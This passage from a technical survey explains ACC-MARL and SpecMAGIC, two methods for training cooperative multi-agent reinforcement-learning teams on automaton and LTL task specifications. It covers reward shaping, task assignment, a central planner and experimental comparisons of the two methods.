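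Other researchers have trained teams on formal specifications from the start, but usually on one fixed task. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) train the agents' policies while learning how to divide the team's reward machine among the agents. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026) automatically generate the team's reward machine from a logical specification and an abstract model of the environment, then split it into one machine per agent.

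### ACC-MARL: every agent sees every task

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents ACC-MARL, which trains a team to handle tasks given at runtime. Each agent gets its own DFA, and the team succeeds if every DFA accepts. As in a cDFA, keeping the automata separate avoids building a joint automaton.

Each agent chooses its own moves without communicating, but it sees the whole environment from its own position. After every move, the program progresses each agent's DFA with that agent's label and gives every agent all the remaining DFAs. In the door example, agent 2 can therefore tell from agent 1's DFA that agent 1 still needs the room. Together, the environment state and the remaining DFAs make the team's task Markovian again. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that as the discount factor approaches 1, the best joint policy with this input succeeds as often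 as the best one that remembers the whole episode.

A pretrained encoder, frozen during training, turns each DFA into a RAD embedding. All the agents use copies of one policy network, which takes as input the agent's index, the agent's observation of the environment and the embeddings of all the tasks. The network first condenses these into a vector of 32 numbers, which can represent whether the agent should work on its own task or help another agent. During training, some agents receive a DFA that is already satisfied, so the policy also learns to help others when the agent has no task of its own to complete.

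### Rewarding individuals without losing the team

The team receives a reward of 1 when every DFA has accepted and 0 at every other step. To make learning easier, ACC-MARL gives each agent the same kind of shaping reward as PlatoLTL, with a score Φᵢ that is 1 if agent i's DFA has accepted and 0 otherwise:

γΦᵢ(next) − Φᵢ(now).

With ACC-MARL's discount factor of 0.99, an agent receives an extra 0.99 when it completes its own task. It then loses 0.01 at every step while its teammates are still working.

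With one agent, such shaping cannot change which policy is best. For several agents, Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping does not change the Nash equilibria, the joint policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. The best team policy is one of these equilibria, so shaping preserves it.

There can also be bad equilibria. Suppose agent 1 never goes to the door and agent 2 never goes to the button. Neither can improve the result alone, because going to the door is useless unless the other agent goes to the button, and vice versa. Shaping preserves this equilibrium too, but Devlin and Kudenko show that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they explore. Shaping is therefore guaranteed not to rule out the best team policy, but only experiments can show whether training finds it.

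The extra rewards may also fail to cancel at the end of an episode. They cancel only if the score returns to 0 when the episode ends, and the published definition includes no such reset. An agent whose own task is complete at the end of a T-step episode then keeps a total bonus of γᵀ, even if the team has failed. For 100 steps this bonus is 0.37, which could make it worthwhile for an agent to finish its own task and leave a teammate outside the door. Devlin and Kudenko's proof covers infinite sequences of moves, where the bonus shrinks to zero.

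### Which parts mattered

Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested ACC-MARL on grids with numbered tokens, doors and buttons. Buttons-2 and Buttons-4 have two and four agents, which start in similar situations and have to open doors for each other. In Rooms-2 and Rooms-4, some agents start closer to certain tokens than others. Training used RAD DFAs with at most five states.

Removing the shaped reward hurt performance the most. Without it, no version of the method got beyond a poor solution in any of the four layouts. Progression also mattered, since agents that received only the original DFAs and had to track progress with a recurrent network succeeded at most half the time in the two-agent layouts.

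The pretrained embeddings had mixed results. In Buttons-2, policies that used them succeeded on 82% of RAD tasks, compared with 86% for policies that learned an encoder from scratch. In Rooms-2, the two versions performed about the same by the end of training, though results were more consistent with the pretrained embeddings. With two agents, the embeddings helped on sequences with permanent prohibitions but not on RAD tasks or plain sequences.

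With four agents, the pretrained embeddings clearly helped. In Buttons-4, the success rate on RAD tasks was 74% with them and 57% without. Some of the gap may come from smaller batches, because the version without pretrained embeddings ran out of GPU memory in the four-agent layouts and had to train on 32 copies of the environment at a time instead of 64. Using a frozen encoder also has the practical benefit of reducing memory use, since there are fewer weights to train.

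Success fell sharply on larger automata. In Buttons-2, the policy with pretrained embeddings succeeded on 82% of RAD tasks with at most five states, but only 52% when the limit was ten. The encoder was pretrained on automata with up to ten states, so unfamiliar input to the encoder is not the obvious explanation. The policy, however, was trained only on small tasks. Longer tasks also leave more chances for a mistake, and one agent's failure fails the whole team.

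### Who should do which task

The program can also use the trained value functions to decide which agent gets which DFA. At the start of an episode, it adds up the agents' value estimates for every possible assignment and picks the one with the highest total. If one agent is already in the room with token 6, the assignment that gives it "reach token 6" should have the highest total.

Choosing assignments by value instead of at random made almost no difference in the Buttons layouts, where the agents are nearly interchangeable, but it helped in the Rooms layouts. There, for policies that learned their own encoders, it raised success on RAD tasks from 87% to 91% with two agents and from 60% to 67% with four.

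Four agents have only 24 possible assignments, so trying them all takes little computation, but ten agents have more than 3.6 million. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suggest that a learned method could replace the exhaustive search for large teams.

Recordings of individual episodes also show the agents cooperating. In one, both agents had to enter the same room. One pressed the button while the other stepped into the doorway and then held the door open for its teammate, so they could go in together instead of taking turns. In another, agent 2 could finish by reaching either token 0, which was in the other room, or tokens 1 and 5 in order. Agent 1, which had no task, opened the door so that agent 2 could take the shorter option. These are selected examples, so they show that the policies can cooperate in these ways but not how often they do.

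### Requirements that involve several agents

In ACC-MARL, the environment creates the need for cooperation. Each DFA reads only one agent's labels, so no collection of them can require two agents to be in green at the same time, or forbid agent 1 from entering magenta until agent 2 has been to blue. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, add requirements of this kind. In their system, every agent has its own LTL formula, and the team may also have dependency and count requirements, written with four operators:

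- α Req β requires β to happen before α happens for the first time. "Enter₂ Req inspect₁" means that robot 1 must inspect an area before robot 2 first enters it.
- α EachReq β requires a new β before each separate occurrence of α, so robot 1 would have to inspect the area again before every later visit.
- Sync[I, α, m] requires at least m of the agents in the set I to satisfy α at the same time step.
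- Async[I, α, m] requires at least m of them to satisfy α at some point, not necessarily together.

Count requirements can also be negated. If α means "working on the object", ¬Sync[I, α, 3] prevents three robots from working on it at once.

The operators are shorthand for ordinary LTL. For example, α Req β means ¬α U β, so β has to happen even if α never does. Sync[{1, 2, 3}, green, 2] means F(green₁ ∧ green₂) ∨ F(green₁ ∧ green₃) ∨ F(green₂ ∧ green₃). The shorthand makes formulas for large teams much shorter. One of the ten-agent tests requires at least seven agents to visit magenta, which would take a separate LTL clause for each of the 120 groups of seven.

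### Planning without the joint automaton

SpecMAGIC divides the work between a central planner and one policy per robot. The planner treats each robot's formula, the dependency requirement and the count requirement as separate components. It turns each component's automaton into a list of reach-avoid sequences, as DeepLTL does, and then looks for a way to carry out one sequence from every list together. It builds a tree in which each node records how far every component has progressed:

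1. It picks a node of the tree at random, and then a random group of components that still have steps left.
2. It advances each of these components by one step, choosing a sequence at random for any component that does not have one yet.
3. It combines everything these steps must reach with everything that any component must avoid, including the components that did not advance.
4. If reaching the combined targets would break a prohibition, it discards the attempt. Otherwise it adds the result to the tree as a new node.
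5. It stops when some node has completed a sequence for every component. The path from the root to that node is the plan.

In one example, robot 1 must reach magenta before it touches blue, and robot 2 must reach blue before it touches yellow. Robot 1 also cannot go to magenta until robot 2 has been to blue (magenta₁ Req blue₂), and both robots must be in green at the same time. One valid plan sends robot 2 to blue while robot 1 avoids blue and magenta, then sends robot 1 to magenta, and finally both to green.

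Each robot's policy receives only that robot's current step. The policies adapt GenZ-LTL, which treats avoidance as a constraint, and also count a collision with another robot as a violation. In training, each robot receives its own random step and its own reward. A shared team reward would not suit this design, because the same two steps might need to happen together under one specification and independently under another. The planner handles this difference by deciding when each robot moves to its next step, and it replans whenever any component's automaton changes state.

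This also lets one robot wait for another. In one recorded episode, two robots had to be in magenta together. Robot 1 arrived at step 289, and the planner kept magenta as the target until both robots were there at step 349.

### What the planner guarantees

Guo and colleagues prove that the planner is sound, meaning that any plan it returns satisfies the whole specification. They also prove that it is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a suitable plan exists, the chance of finding one approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows.

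Both results apply only to the plan. While carrying it out, a robot can still touch a forbidden zone, collide with a teammate or run out of time. A plan may also be impossible to carry out, because the compatibility check covers only the logic of the propositions. If one component requires robot 1 to be in blue and another requires it to be in green, the planner can combine them into "robot 1 in blue and green" under the check as described, although the zones may not overlap. Completeness does not limit how long the search takes, and the program stops after a fixed number of attempts.

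In practice the search was short. The table compares it with the automaton for the full specification, which SpecMAGIC does not need.

| Robots | States in the product automaton | Nodes in the search tree | Attempts | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 8 | 65 | 0.02 s |
| 5 | 1,789 | 10 | 320 | 0.17 s |
| 10 | more than 118,000 | 13 | 477 | 8.64 s |

The figure for ten robots is a lower bound, because the program could not finish building the automaton within an hour. The two sizes are also not directly comparable, because the automaton covers every possible way of doing the task, while the tree stops growing at the first plan that works. A fairer comparison is with a planner that searches the product automaton for a path. With three robots, this planner led to about the same success rate as SpecMAGIC but took much longer to plan. With more than three, it found no path within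 ten minutes.

Separate components do not remove the exponential growth altogether. An automaton for the count requirement "at least seven of the ten robots visit magenta" must track which robots have already been there, which takes 849 states. Planning time rose about fiftyfold between five and ten robots, although the number of attempts rose by only half. This time includes finding sequences for each component, so the large count and dependency requirements probably account for much of the increase.

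The planner also returns the first plan that satisfies the specification rather than searching for the best one, even if that plan sends each robot to the opposite side of the room. Guo and colleagues considered using value functions to guide the search, but scoring later steps would require predicting where every robot will be by then.

### SpecMAGIC against ACC-MARL

Guo and colleagues compared the two systems with three robots in ZoneEnv, training each system for 15 million steps. ACC-MARL cannot express the dependency and count requirements, so they tested it only where each robot had a separate task. Each cell gives the success and violation rates.

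| Tasks | ACC-MARL | SpecMAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, with nothing to avoid | 77% / 19% | 97% / 2% |
| Simple, with zones to avoid | 60% / 37% | 98% / 1% |
| Separate tasks from ACC-MARL's training distribution | 21% / 66% | 95% / 4% |
| Separate tasks with longer sequences | 4% / 74% | 96% / 4% |
| Longer sequences with dependencies | – | 84% / 10% |
| Longer sequences with counts | – | 94% / 6% |
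| Longer sequences with both | – | 83% / 8% |

The gap is very large, but the test put ACC-MARL in conditions it was not designed for. ACC-MARL assumes that every agent sees the whole environment, whereas these robots had only lidar. Its published experiments also used grids, where moving is trivial, while each robot here had to steer and accelerate. ACC-MARL failed most of the tasks from its own training distribution, so its 4% on longer sequences is weak evidence about how well automaton embeddings generalise.

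On the simple tasks, which had no zones to avoid, ACC-MARL still had a violation rate of 19%. Entering the wrong zone cannot violate such a task, so these violations were presumably collisions. The results therefore support SpecMAGIC's combination of short steps and safety constraints for robots with limited sensors, but they do not show which system would do better on ACC-MARL's own grids.

SpecMAGIC has an extra difficulty there because its planner doesn't represent the door. If agent 1's task is to reach a token in the closed room, the planner sends agent 1 to the token, and agent 2 has no reason to go to the button. A user who knew about the door could add a requirement such as F(doorway₁ ∧ button₂), but ACC-MARL's agents learned to open doors for each other without such a requirement. GenZ-LTL had the same weakness with the purple zones that made the green ones disappear.

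SpecMAGIC can also run with a different number of robots than it was trained with. Success fell noticeably when the team grew, for example from three robots to ten, because the space was more crowded than in training. Policies trained in larger teams did better, and their success did not fall when the team shrank.

### Full sight or a central planner

ACC-MARL's agents can work without exchanging messages only because each of them can see everything. Each agent needs to know its teammates' labels to keep their DFAs up to date. If a wall hid the token in the room, agent 2 could not tell whether agent 1 had reached it, and might leave the button too early or too late. ACC-MARL also cannot handle tasks that never end, because it relies on DFAs.

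SpecMAGIC's robots need to observe only their surroundings, and the system accepts tasks that never end. On patrols without team requirements, it violated the specification in 5% of episodes. With dependencies, the rate was 15%, and the robots completed fewer rounds. The system depends on a central planner that must receive every robot's labels throughout the task and tell each robot when to start its next step. A robot that lost contact would keep pursuing its last step, which might be to wait in the magenta area for a teammate that had already come and left. Guo and colleagues name the central planner as the system's main limitation and plan to look for a decentralised replacement.
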